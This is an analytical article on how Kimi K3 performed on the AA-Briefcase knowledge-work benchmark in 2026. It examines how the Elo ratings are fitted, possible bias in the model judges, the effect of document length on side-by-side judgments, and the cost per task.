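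The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* summed up the difference by writing that stronger models "fail more quietly", meeting the obvious requirements but missing details that are clear only to someone who combines several sources. "Quietly" is apt, because an omission in a finished report is harder to notice than a missing report. But the rest of the description is too generous to the models. They also missed some requirements from the task itself, and the failure rate was about 45 percent on checks that needed no source files, so many mistakes may have had nothing to do with combining sources.

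There is no published breakdown of K3's failures, but its overall pass rate of 51 percent makes it unlikely that K3 often failed to submit usable work. If it had submitted nothing usable on a fifth of the tasks, it would have needed to pass about 64 percent of the checks on the rest to reach that average, well above Fable 5's average for the whole test. Most of K3's failed checks therefore probably concerned files that it finished and submitted, and a user would have had to read those files closely to find the problems.

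## Evidence from side-by-side comparisons

In side-by-side comparisons in July 2026, Kimi K3's analysis was about as good as Claude Fable 5's, but its presentation was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol's. Artificial Analysis rates analysis and presentation separately, each time using a judge model to compare two models' submissions for the same task and pick a winner or declare a tie. According to Artificial Analysis's launch article, the criterion for analysis is which work is more thorough, rigorous and well supported, and the criterion for presentation is which work is more professionally presented.

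The ratings in this table come from Artificial Analysis's article of 21 July, and the win rates assume the standard Elo formula.

| Comparison | K3's rating | Rival's rating | K3's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, against Claude Fable 5 | 1754 | 1744 | 51% |
| Presentation, against Claude Opus 4.8 | 1471 | 1492 | 47% |
| Presentation, against GPT-5.6 Sol | 1471 | 1660 | 25% |

### How wins become ratings

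Suppose two agents each write a memo on whether a bank should raise an account fee. One memo gives a single estimate of the extra revenue. The other also works out how many customers could leave before the bank lost money, but puts the result in a table that runs off the page. A judge would probably prefer the second memo's analysis and the first memo's presentation, so each agent would get one win.

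Artificial Analysis fits the ratings to the wins and losses of all the models together. Under the standard Elo formula, a model's expected win rate depends only on the gap between its rating and its opponent's:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The gap is the model's rating minus its opponent's, and a tie counts as half a win. The expected win rate is 50 percent when the ratings are equal, 64 percent with a lead of 100 points, and 91 percent with a lead of 400. Conversely, a model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons leads its opponent by 400 × log10(60/40), or about 70 points.

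The win rates here assume that Artificial Analysis uses this standard scale of 400 points. On a different scale, the models would be in the same order, but a given gap would correspond to a different win rate.

Ratings can be used to compare two models that were never compared directly. If K3 and Fable 5 each beat a third model three times out of four, both should be rated about 191 points above it, and the rating formula predicts an even contest between them. This prediction could be wrong if K3's style of work does well against some models and badly against others.

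A rating also reflects how often a model wins, not by how much. If the judge preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's slides to K3's on most tasks because they were slightly neater, the gap between the two models' ratings would still be large.

K3's ratings of 1754 for analysis and 1471 for presentation come from separate sets of comparisons. Each rating shows only how K3 did against other models on that measure, so the 283-point gap doesn't show how much better its analysis was than its presentation. K3's July ratings also can't be compared with those of models tested in the autumn, because Artificial Analysis changed its sampling and re-anchored the scale in September.

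### Analysis: level with Claude Fable 5

K3's 10-point lead on analysis gives it an expected win rate of 51.4 percent against Fable 5. If the two models were compared once on each of the 91 tasks, K3 would win about 47 times and Fable 5 about 44.

K3 and Fable 5 are best treated as tied on analytical quality. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis reported that K3 almost reached Fable 5's level, and four days later K3 was slightly ahead, although neither model had a new version. Artificial Analysis itself described the two ratings as "comparable". Gigazine called K3 the best model on analysis, which matches the numbers but makes too much of a small lead.

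The July article gives no margins of error. Artificial Analysis's early December leaderboard gives margins of 7 to 12 points in each direction for the leading models' combined scores. The margin for the analysis score alone is probably wider, since that score is based on only part of the evidence. A 10-point lead is too small to show that either model was better.

K3's tie with Fable 5 was still a strong result, because Fable 5 had led on analysis when the test launched in June. The tie also fits the pass-or-fail results, where K3 came second to Fable 5 by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

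It is less clear how well the judges could tell whether an analysis was right. Artificial Analysis's methodology includes the full instructions for judges who mark pass-or-fail checks, but not for those who compare submissions. The launch article mentions criteria specific to each task, so these judges probably receive some guidance. Readers can't see whether that guidance includes the correct figures, or whether the judges can open any of the source files.

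A judge without the source files or the correct figures can check whether a forecast states its assumptions and whether the conclusion follows from them, but it can't tell if the forecast uses last year's prices. A busy manager could miss that error too, so K3's rating is good evidence that its analysis would impress such a reader, but weaker evidence that the analysis was sound.

### Presentation: behind GPT-5.6 Sol

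GPT-5.6 Sol leads K3 by 189 points on presentation, which implies an expected win rate of about 75 percent, or 68 wins in 91 tasks. This gap is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 leads K3 by only 21 points, which implies a win rate of 53 percent, or about 48 wins to 43.

Artificial Analysis called K3's presentation "comparatively weaker", but it was comparing K3 with models that were strong on presentation. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model when Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed it on 9 July. K3 was almost level with Opus 4.8, which had tied with Fable 5 for the lead on presentation in June. Users had little reason to expect ugly documents from K3, although they could probably get better-looking ones from GPT-5.6 Sol.

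How much this matters depends on the work. A company that puts every slide deck into its own template will redo much of the formatting anyway, but appearance is a large part of what a user asks for in a mock-up of an app's screens.

### Whether checking the pages helps

An agent usually makes a slide deck by writing code, and the code doesn't show whether a heading covers a chart or whether a table runs off the slide. To find these faults, the agent has to look at the finished slides with the image viewer.

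In June, the two models with the highest presentation ratings used the viewer far more than lower-rated models did. Fable 5 averaged 21 inspections per task, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 12, and GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 2.

Artificial Analysis headed this finding "Visual review improves presentation quality". That is a causal claim, but the evidence is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are both Anthropic models and had the two highest overall scores in June. Anthropic may have trained them to design better slides and, separately, to check their work more often. A capable model may also do more of everything that makes a document good, including checking it.

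Fable 5 inspected its pages nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8, yet the two tied on presentation. If inspections help, the first few probably matter most because they reveal the obvious faults. MiniMax's models also used the image viewer heavily, but MiniMax-M3 scored 240 points below Opus 4.8 overall. Frequent checking therefore doesn't make up for other weaknesses, though the overall score is weak evidence about presentation because it also measures correctness.

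The chart behind the finding also leaves out models that can't process images and models that never used the viewer. If any of these models produced excellent slides, that would strongly suggest that inspecting slides isn't essential.

A better test would run the same model twice on the same tasks, once with the image viewer and once without. Artificial Analysis describes no such experiment in the launch article. Inspection plausibly helps, since an agent can't fix a fault it hasn't noticed, but the size of the effect is unknown.

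The July article doesn't report how often K3 used the viewer. GPT-5.6 Sol took far fewer turns than K3 and had much better presentation, so K3's weak presentation wasn't simply due to too few turns. K3 may have checked its pages too rarely, or checked them often but failed to recognise or repair what was wrong. Telling K3 to check every page before it submits could help with the first problem, but the second would need a better model or a human editor.

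### Who judged K3

A judge model may prefer work by models from the same developer, perhaps because their style resembles its own. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judge models from three companies. One judge decides each comparison, and the firm assigns each judge a similar share of the comparisons.

The current judges for comparisons are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This panel can't have produced K3's July ratings, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after Artificial Analysis had published them. Kira (2026), in *What is AA-Briefcase?*, a blog post from the customer-service software company eesel, reported on 23 June that the judges were the three models that also mark the pass-or-fail checks. Those models may still have been the judges four weeks later, when Artificial Analysis published K3's ratings, but the July article doesn't name the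 panel.

Both panels include judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none from Moonshot. If judges favour models from their own developer, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may each benefit from one judge in three, while K3 gets no benefit. This bias would make K3 look worse than it was.

The Claude judge decides a third of the comparisons. If it gave Fable 5 ten extra wins in every hundred of those, K3's win rate against Fable 5 would fall by about three percentage points, or about 23 Elo points. That is more than twice the gap between the two models on analysis, so even a modest bias could hide a small lead for K3.

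GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over K3 on presentation is too large for bias in the OpenAI judge alone to explain. Even if that judge had decided a third of the comparisons between the two models and chosen GPT-5.6 Sol every time, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to win about 62 percent of the rest to reach 75 percent overall. A 62 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of nearly 90 points.

Artificial Analysis could measure family bias by publishing each judge's ratings separately. If the Claude judge rated Fable 5 well above K3 on analysis and the other two judges didn't, family bias could help explain the tie. Neither the July article nor the methodology gives this breakdown.

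The panel also can't correct a preference that all three judges share. If they all favor long reports, replacing one judge with another won't remove the bias, and collecting more comparisons only makes the biased result more precise. When it fits the ratings, the current version of the test estimates how reliable the judges are. This estimate can account for random mistakes, but not for a shared preference.

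### What lawyers' comparisons show

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested side-by-side comparisons against checklists by having 51 lawyers assess documents for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion. The legal software company Harvey supplied the tasks, and one of its employees co-wrote the paper.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write all the documents at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The levels differed in six respects, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against a rubric or compared them in pairs. The researchers then checked which method ranked the documents in the intended order.

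Comparisons matched the intended order far better than rubrics did. For each task, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the resulting order matches the intended one and −1 if it is reversed. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also quicker. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for scoring a document with a rubric.

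Much of the 0.908 comes from pooling judgments, because individual lawyers were far less accurate. They preferred the document of higher intended quality in 66.9 percent of comparisons, while rubric scores favoured it in 54.2 percent. Each pair of quality levels received between 11 and 23 judgments, enough for a modest individual tendency to produce the right order on most tasks. K3's AA-Briefcase ratings also benefit from pooling, since they draw on many comparisons across many tasks.

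The study used the two methods for different purposes than AA-Briefcase does, so its result doesn't show that K3's analytical rating is more trustworthy than its pass rate. Yang and colleagues varied how deep, precise and complete the documents were, which is close to what a judge of analytical quality looks for. They didn't plant wrong figures for the lawyers to find. The checks in AA-Briefcase test whether a model found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, and a side-by-side comparison can easily miss a mistake in either.

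In the study, two documents of different quality also received the same score on about three-quarters of the individual rubric criteria. The AA-Briefcase checks, by contrast, separated the leading models fairly well in July. The low figure of 0.150 shows that a rubric can miss differences in quality, but not that the AA-Briefcase rubrics do.

### Length

A person who always chose the longer document would have matched Yang and colleagues' intended quality ranking in 99.3 percent of comparisons. The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

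To test how much length mattered, the researchers kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one but still of lower quality. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent document 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent in the original pairs.

The researchers used a simple model to separate the effect of length from everything else. If length helps the excellent document before the reversal exactly as much as it hurts it afterwards, its contribution is half the drop:

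(70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 percentage points

The lawyers preferred the excellent document 70.3 percent of the time, which is 20.3 points above an even split. Length accounts for about two-thirds of that advantage. With length balanced, they would have preferred the excellent document about 57 percent of the time.

This result suggests that even experienced professionals may take length as a sign of quality when they compare two documents. It isn't a pure measure of bias, because a longer legal document may cover more exceptions and be more useful. The rewriting may also have changed the weaker documents in ways other than length.

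Eight models also judged the documents, and all of them recovered the intended order better through comparisons than through rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the document of higher intended quality in 89.0 percent of comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 82.0 percent and GPT-5.4 in 59.9 percent. Claude and Gemini beat the lawyers' 66.9 percent. They may be better judges than the lawyers, or they may favour long documents more strongly, which would also have raised their scores on these pairs. The 300 reversed comparisons can't settle which explanation is right, because lawyers judged them. Claude wrote every document, so the study also can't show whether Claude judges favour Claude's work over a rival's.

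On each task, the researchers compared each model's ranking of the three quality levels with the lawyers' ranking. In side-by-side comparisons, the average correlation was 0.375 for GPT-5.4 and 0.611 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers also tried to predict each judge's choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.57 for GPT-5.4, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini agreed more with the lawyers, but its choices also depended more visibly on surface features. Some of that agreement may therefore reflect shared tastes in length and layout rather than a shared understanding of the law.

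Long deliverables could have raised K3's analytical rating. Artificial Analysis reports that K3 averaged 120,000 tokens per task, but that figure includes reasoning and code as well as the finished work. The July article doesn't give the length of K3's reports relative to Fable 5's, so outsiders can't correct for it.

### Polish

Human examiners can also mistake good presentation for good analysis. In *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026), nine examiners at a Norwegian university compared 107 law exam papers that the university had already graded in the usual way. Each examiner made 90 comparisons, and software combined the results into a ranking for each of two courses. The course coordinators then divided each ranking into grades.

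The rankings were very consistent, with reliability scores of 0.85 and 0.89 out of 1. More than 90 percent of the papers stayed within one grade of their previous result, though fewer than half kept the same grade. The differences tended to favour papers that were easy to read. A reviewer praised the clear structure of 16 of the 26 papers that gained a grade through comparison, and criticised the readability of 17 of the 25 that lost one.

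One paper rose from a C to an A. Two experts reread it and independently gave it a strong D and a weak C, finding its structure very clear but its legal reasoning superficial and inconsistent. Egelandsdal and Færstad suggest that the examiners may have agreed so well partly because they all responded to clarity and organisation. For the same reason, high agreement among the AA-Briefcase judges wouldn't prove that they had recognised the best analysis.

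Some of this was probably due to haste. In one of the two courses, four of the five examiners typically took about a minute and a half or less to compare two papers, and some examiners admitted they hadn't read everything. A model judge doesn't get tired or bored, and it can process both submissions in full. But haste can't be the only reason surface features influence a comparison, since they also helped predict the model judges' choices in the lawyers' study.

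Polished presentation probably did not inflate K3's analytical rating. K3 ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 on presentation, so judges who mistook a professional appearance for good analysis would have favored those two models more than K3. Report length is a more serious concern. Artificial Analysis could address it by repeating some of the comparisons between K3 and Fable 5 with reports of similar length, and by having specialists with access to the source files judge a few dozen of the same pairs.

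## The combined score and what second place meant

On 21 July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked second on AA-Briefcase's combined score, the AA-Briefcase Elo. Its score of 1543 was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5 and 42 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, K3 ranked fifth.

### How three measures become one number

The checks produce a percentage, while the comparisons produce wins, losses and ties. To put them in the same form, Artificial Analysis turns the checks into what its methodology calls synthetic matches. The model that has already received better marks wins the match, without a judge comparing the two submissions. The software then fits the ratings by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the actual results most probable.

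Suppose models A and B do a task with four checks, and each check counts as one match.

| Match | Result | A's points |
|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | Both pass | 0.5 |
| Check 2 | Only A passes | 1 |
| Check 3 | Only A passes | 1 |
| Check 4 | Only B passes | 0 |
| Analysis | Tie | 0.5 |
| Presentation | B wins | 0 |

On the checks alone, A scores 2.5 out of 4. If A's chance of winning a match is p, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, the probability of these results is proportional to p^2.5 × (1 − p)^1.5. This is largest when p is 2.5/4, or 62.5 percent. That corresponds to a lead for A of 400 × log10(2.5/1.5), or about 89 points.

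The other two matches go less well for A. If all six matches count equally, A scores 3 out of 6 and the models get the same rating. If each of the three measures counts for a third instead, A's scores of 62.5 percent on checks, 50 percent on analysis and zero on presentation average 37.5 percent, which puts A about 89 points behind. So the same two pieces of work can put A ahead, level or behind, depending on the weights.

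With many models, the software adjusts all the ratings together until each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The results determine only the gaps between ratings, since adding 100 points to every rating would leave the expected wins unchanged, so the firm has to fix one rating, currently that of GPT-5.5 at medium effort. The fixed rating may have been different in July.

### How much the weighting matters

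The methodology doesn't give the weight of each measure in the combined score. This matters for K3 because its results against GPT-5.6 Sol resemble A's against B. K3 was ahead on the checks but 189 points behind on presentation.

If the combined score were a plain average of the ratings on the three measures, K3 could lead GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 points overall while trailing by 189 on presentation only if its leads on checks and analysis added up to 3 × 42 + 189, or 315 points. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have come second if presentation had counted for more than about 45 percent of the score instead of a third. The firm pools matches rather than averaging ratings, so 45 percent is only a rough guide. Still, a user who mainly needs slide decks could reasonably have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of K3.

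Fable 5's lead over K3 depended less on the weights. Fable 5 passed more checks, scored almost the same on analysis, and had tied for first on presentation in June. Unless Fable 5 had since fallen behind K3 on presentation, K3 could have come first only if analysis had made up nearly all of the combined score.

The result also depends on what counts as a synthetic match, which the methodology doesn't specify either. If each check is a match and ties count as half a win, a model's expected win rate is 50 percent plus half its lead in pass rate. K3's lead of 9.2 percentage points over GPT-5.6 Sol would then give it a win rate of 54.6 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 32 Elo points. Fable 5's lead of 5 percentage points over K3 would correspond to about 17 Elo points.

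If a match covers a whole task instead, small differences can become very large. If one model passes six of ten checks on every task and its rival passes five, the first model wins 55 percent of the time when each check is a match, which gives it a 35-point lead. It wins every match when each one covers a whole task, and no finite gap in points fits that result.

### What gaps of 31 and 42 points mean

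The top three models were close together, with a clear drop to the next two. Fable 5's 31-point lead over K3 means that it should beat K3 about 54 times in 100, and K3's 42-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means that K3 should win about 56 times in 100. K3 should beat Claude Sonnet 5 about 71 times in 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 about 76 times.

These win rates combine the results of checks and comparisons, so they don't mean that a manager who saw both reports would prefer Fable 5's report 54 percent of the time.

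The gaps also might not appear again in a second test, since each model attempted each task only once. The July articles give no margins of error. The early December leaderboard gives margins of about 10 points either way, but they are hard to interpret because Artificial Analysis labels them "CI", for confidence interval, without stating the confidence level or which sources of error they cover.

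If K3 and its rivals had similar margins in July and their errors were independent, the margin on the difference between two models would be about 14 points. Both gaps would then be too large to be noise. But the July margins were probably wider, because Artificial Analysis said in September that it had changed its sampling to make the ratings more stable.

The December margins also look too narrow to account for the luck of which tasks the firm wrote. Suppose the share of matches that K3 wins against GPT-5.6 Sol varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is a guess. The average over 91 tasks would then have a standard error of 30/√91, or about 3.1 percentage points, equivalent to about 22 Elo points. K3's lead of 42 Elo points would be nearly two standard errors, and its 31-point deficit to Fable 5 would be about one and a half.

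Even that may be optimistic, because the 91 tasks come from only four projects. If K3 happened to cope well with how one company's files were organised, it would have benefited on every task in that project. The July scores are therefore good evidence that K3 was among the top three models, fairly good evidence that it was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and weaker evidence that it was behind Fable 5 on office work in general.

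### Why K3's score kept changing

Artificial Analysis published three sets of scores within a week, in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), its article on K3, and its article on Claude Opus 5. The Claude Opus 5 article doesn't give a score for K3.

| Date | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 1583 | 1547 | 1495 |
| 21 July | 1574 | 1543 | 1501 |
| 24 July | 1574 | Not given | 1505 |

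In the first four days, K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52 points to 42. K3 overtook Fable 5 on analysis in the same period because its rating fell less, from 1760 to 1754, while Fable 5's fell from 1764 to 1744.

Adding a model can move the other models' ratings. Suppose Fable 5 leads K3 by 31 points, and a new model wins half its matches against each of them. These results suggest that Fable 5 and K3 are equally good, so the next fit brings their ratings closer together.

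The firm was adding models at the time. On 22 July, for example, Artificial Analysis' *How Thinking Machines Lab’s Inkling performs on agentic knowledge work* (2026) reported a score of 836 for Inkling, an open-weight model. The articles don't identify which additions moved K3's score, and the firm may also have run more comparisons between models it had already tested.

The score of 1548 in Moonshot's official description of K3 is harder to explain. Moonshot dated its scores to 23 July, but it listed Fable 5 at 1583, which matches the figure from 17 July. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at 1574 on both 21 and 24 July. Moonshot may have copied an older set of scores, or the website may briefly have shown ratings that differed from those in the articles.

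### What version 1.1 changed

In September the firm introduced AA-Briefcase v1.1, which fits the ratings with a method called Crowd-BT. The earlier method treated every verdict as equally trustworthy. Crowd-BT allows for judges who sometimes prefer the worse submission:

chance that the judge picks A = r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q)

Here q is A's expected win rate according to the ratings, and r is the judge's reliability. If the judge is perfectly reliable, r is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary Elo model. A judge with an r of 0.5 is no more accurate than a coin toss.

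If A wins 75 percent of its comparisons, the ordinary model gives it a lead of 191 points. If r is 0.9, some of A's losses were probably mistakes by the judge, and q has to be 81.25 percent to produce the same results. A's lead is then about 255 points. Allowing for unreliable judges widens the gaps between models.

Artificial Analysis estimates reliability from past AA-Briefcase judgments, separately for analysis and presentation. The synthetic matches need no allowance for reliability because the software decides them by a fixed rule. The firm says the order of the models stayed largely the same after the change.

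The firm also changed the sampling, the scale and the comparison judges that month. Together, the changes lowered the score of Claude Opus 5 at max effort by 67 points, from 1720 in July to 1653 in early December, with no sign that its work had got worse.

For the same reason, the 98-point gap between Fable 5's score of 1574 in July and K3.1 Pro's 1672 in December doesn't show how much better K3.1 Pro is.

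AA-Briefcase also counts for 15 percent of the current Intelligence Index. The firm converts a model's Elo for the Index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2000, so a gap of 31 Elo points changes the Index by less than a quarter of a point. Raschka (2026) explains in the notes to his gallery of model designs that the firm freezes the Elo used in the Index, while the Elo on the website can continue to change. A model's Index score can therefore be based on an AA-Briefcase rating that no longer appears on the leaderboard.

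### The model in first place

Fable 5's score probably includes work by another model. Anthropic offers a server-side fallback that passes a request to another model, presumably when the first one declines it or a safety filter blocks it. *Four frontier launches in eight days* lists Fable 5 "with fallback" in a coding test, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes Fable 5's Intelligence Index result the same way.

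The July articles on AA-Briefcase don't mention fallback for Fable 5, but the firm probably left it on for this test. The substitute was probably Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) names Opus 4.8 as the fallback in its Index tests of Claude Opus 5, and says that Opus 5 supports fallback as Fable 5 does.

Fallback could have affected the order of the top two. If Opus 4.8 took over a task that Fable 5 would otherwise have failed to complete, Fable 5 got credit for another model's work. Opus 4.8 should win only about 24 percent of its matches against K3, so each takeover would have helped Fable 5 only a little. Opus 4.8 would have needed to take over about 18 percent of the tasks to account for the whole 31-point lead, even if Fable 5 would otherwise have lost every match on those tasks. The firm doesn't report how often fallback happened, but a rate that high seems unlikely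 for ordinary office work.

According to a buyer's guide from Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June because of US export-control requirements, with a return expected around 1 July. Customers therefore couldn't use Fable 5 when AA-Briefcase launched on 18 June, although it led the test. On 24 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) still called Opus 4.8 the highest-scoring available model.

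Fable 5 was probably back on sale by 21 July, so K3 was probably second among available models as well as on the list. If Fable 5 had still been unavailable, K3 would have been the best model on the test that anyone could buy. The evidence that it was back is indirect, since none of it refers to that day. Google added Fable 5 to its test of Android programming on 8 July, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026). MemClaw (2026), which has models grade one another's answers, got answers from Fable 5 for a run labelled "July25".

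### How long second place lasted

K3 held second place from 17 July until 24 July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 1720 at max effort, and two of its lower-effort settings also scored above Fable 5. The leaderboard lists each setting separately, so Opus 5 took the top three places and K3 dropped to fifth, or third if each model is counted once.

Opus 5 led by a much wider margin than Fable 5 had. It was 146 points ahead of Fable 5 and 177 ahead of K3's score of 21 July, which implies that it would win about 73 percent of its matches against K3. On analysis, K3 had drawn level with the best model at the time shortly before Opus 5 arrived, but Opus 5's analysis rating of 2016 was 262 points above K3's.

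More models passed K3 in the following weeks. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the lead, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-6 Astra was about 85 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, twice K3's lead over Sol in July.

By early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1811, and K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 1672. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. Ten of the top fifteen entries were Anthropic models, several of them the same model at different effort settings. If each model is counted once, K3.1 Pro was seventh.

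Small differences in rank also meant little by then. Only 38 points separated eighth place from fourteenth, and K3.1 Pro was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in thirteenth, a gap well within the margins the firm gives for both.

K3 was outside the top fifteen on version 1.1, so it scored no higher than Opus 5, which was fifteenth with 1653. If K3 was still 177 points behind Opus 5, as it was in July, its score would be about 1476. This estimate is rough because the new fitting method and the other September changes may have moved models by different amounts.

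The firm's broader rankings are no substitute. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, a page comparing Moonshot's models, listed current Intelligence Index scores of 46 for K3.1 Pro and 17 for K3 at low effort. It showed no score for K3 at max effort, the setting that had come second in July.

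## Measured cost and time per task

Artificial Analysis estimated that Kimi K3 cost $10.57 and took 56.4 minutes per task on AA-Briefcase, based on the number of tokens it used, list prices and typical speeds. Most of the estimated cost came from K3 repeatedly reading its own conversation, and the time estimate depended heavily on how fast Moonshot's servers were that week.

### How the firm calculates cost

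An agent rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the cost of reading grows faster than the number of turns. If a conversation starts with 10,000 tokens and grows by 5,000 per turn, the agent reads 325,000 tokens over ten turns and 1.15 million over twenty, more than three times as many.

Providers reduce this cost by caching text the model has already processed and charging less when the same text comes in again. In July, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million tokens of cached input. At those prices, the twenty-turn conversation would cost $3.45 to read without caching and about $0.63 if every repeated token came from the cache.

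The cost of a task is then:

cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Anthropic and OpenAI also charge 25 percent more than the normal input price for text they store in the cache. Moonshot charges no premium if it keeps the text for only five minutes, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a price guide from a billing-software company. Five minutes should usually have been enough for K3, which averaged 41 seconds per turn by the firm's estimate.

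The weakest part of the cost calculation is the share of input that comes from the cache. Artificial Analysis takes token counts from each provider but replaces the actual run's cache share with live measurements of the model's typical share. This is sensible because a single run's share can be unusually low, for example if a request reaches a server that hasn't stored the text. However, the published cost can then change even if the model's work stays the same.

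### Where the $10.57 went

K3's 120,000 output tokens per task cost $1.80 at $15 per million tokens, or 17 percent of the total. The other $8.77 was for input tokens over 83 turns.

Gigazine mislabelled $5.86 of K3's cost as "answer generation" and $2.91 as "inference". If both amounts were for output, K3 would have written about 585,000 tokens per task, nearly five times the number that Artificial Analysis reported. The two amounts add up to exactly $8.77, the sum left for input, so they are almost certainly the charges for new and cached input. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that the firm's cost figures distinguish input, cache hits, cache writes, reasoning and answers, and Gigazine may have matched the segments of a chart to the wrong labels.

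The larger amount was probably for cached input. In that case, K3 read about 19.5 million cached tokens and 970,000 new ones per task, so 95 percent of its input came from the cache. If the smaller amount was for cached input instead, the share would be 83 percent.

One real session with K3 supports the higher figure, $10.57, as a plausible price for a long job, though the session was programming rather than office work. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026), a blogger connected K3 to Anthropic's coding agent and exported the bill for 115 requests. K3 read 13.64 million tokens, nearly 95 percent of them cached, and wrote 82,307. The session cost $7.18, and output made up 17 percent of that, the same share as on AA-Briefcase.

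On this reconstruction, K3 read about 20.5 million tokens per task, or nearly 250,000 in an average turn. That is a quarter of its context window. The total cost is therefore sensitive to small changes in caching:

| Share of input from the cache | K3's cost per task |
|---|---|
| 90% | $13.49 |
| 95.3% (reconstructed) | $10.57 |
| 99% | $8.50 |

Users could pay much more than the published figure if their software prevents cache reuse, for instance by changing the text at the start of the conversation at each turn.

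### Why K3 cost more than Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.8 cost $8.26 per task, according to the figures Gigazine reported, so K3 cost 28 percent more, even though its tokens were 40 percent cheaper in every category. Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The blogger calculated that the traffic from the K3 session would have cost $11.96 at these prices, compared with the $7.18 it actually cost.

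K3 therefore lost its price advantage on AA-Briefcase by using more text, and nearly all of the extra text was input. The two models wrote similar amounts:

| Per task | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 83 | 55 |
| Output tokens | 120,000 | 126,000 |
| Cost of output | $1.80 | $3.15 |
| Cost of reading | $8.77 | $5.11 |
| Total | $10.57 | $8.26 |

At Opus 4.8's input prices, K3's reading would have cost about $14.60, nearly three times what Opus 4.8's did. Much of the difference comes from the number of turns. If both models had added the same amount of text per turn, K3's 83 turns would have required about 2.3 times as much reading as Opus 4.8's 55. The rest must have other causes, such as K3 opening longer files at each step or missing the cache more often, but these can't be separated using the published figures.

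Users can influence some of this cost. An agent that searches a long email export for the relevant messages adds far less text to the conversation than one that prints the whole file, so the user doesn't pay for the unneeded text again at every later turn. The same model might cost noticeably less in a harness that trims or summarises old tool results earlier, although it could lose details it needed.

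### Why the Intelligence Index showed the opposite

Four days earlier, Artificial Analysis had reported that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its Intelligence Index and Opus 4.8 cost $1.80. Those figures and the AA-Briefcase costs can both be right because the two tests use such different tasks.

In July, half of the Index's weight went to tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On these tests, a model usually reads a question, reasons and answers. It rereads little or no earlier conversation, so output accounts for most of the cost. A question of 1,000 tokens with 15,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would cost about $0.23 with K3 and $0.38 with Opus 4.8. The other half went to agent tests, which did not include AA-Briefcase.

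K3 cost 52 percent as much as Opus 4.8 on the Index. Its lower prices alone would have brought the figure to about 60 percent, so K3 must also have used somewhat less text than Opus 4.8, after allowing for the different prices of input and output. On AA-Briefcase, K3 used more than twice as much text as Opus 4.8 by the same measure.

The Index became a better guide to the cost of long jobs in September, when the firm added AA-Briefcase with 15 percent of the weight. By October, K3's cost per Index task was apparently about $2.00 on Moonshot's servers, more than double the July figure. Other tests in the Index had also changed, but AA-Briefcase alone, at $10.57 per task, would account for about $1.59 of the $2.00.

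The July Index figure is relevant to buyers who ask short questions, and the AA-Briefcase figure to buyers who run long projects with many files. Neither figure shows whether K3 is generally cheaper than Opus 4.8.

### What the other models cost

Claude Fable 5, the only model that scored higher than K3 on 21 July, cost $22.30 per task, about twice as much as K3. It was still nearly twice as expensive when each model's cost was divided by the share of checks it passed.

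Fable 5's cost had been much higher at the test's launch on 18 June, when Artificial Analysis put it at more than $31 per task. The firm didn't explain the drop in its July articles, and Anthropic hadn't cut the model's prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when it came out on 9 June, and *Opus 5 Does Fable 5's Job for Half the Price* (2026) gave the same prices on 25 July.

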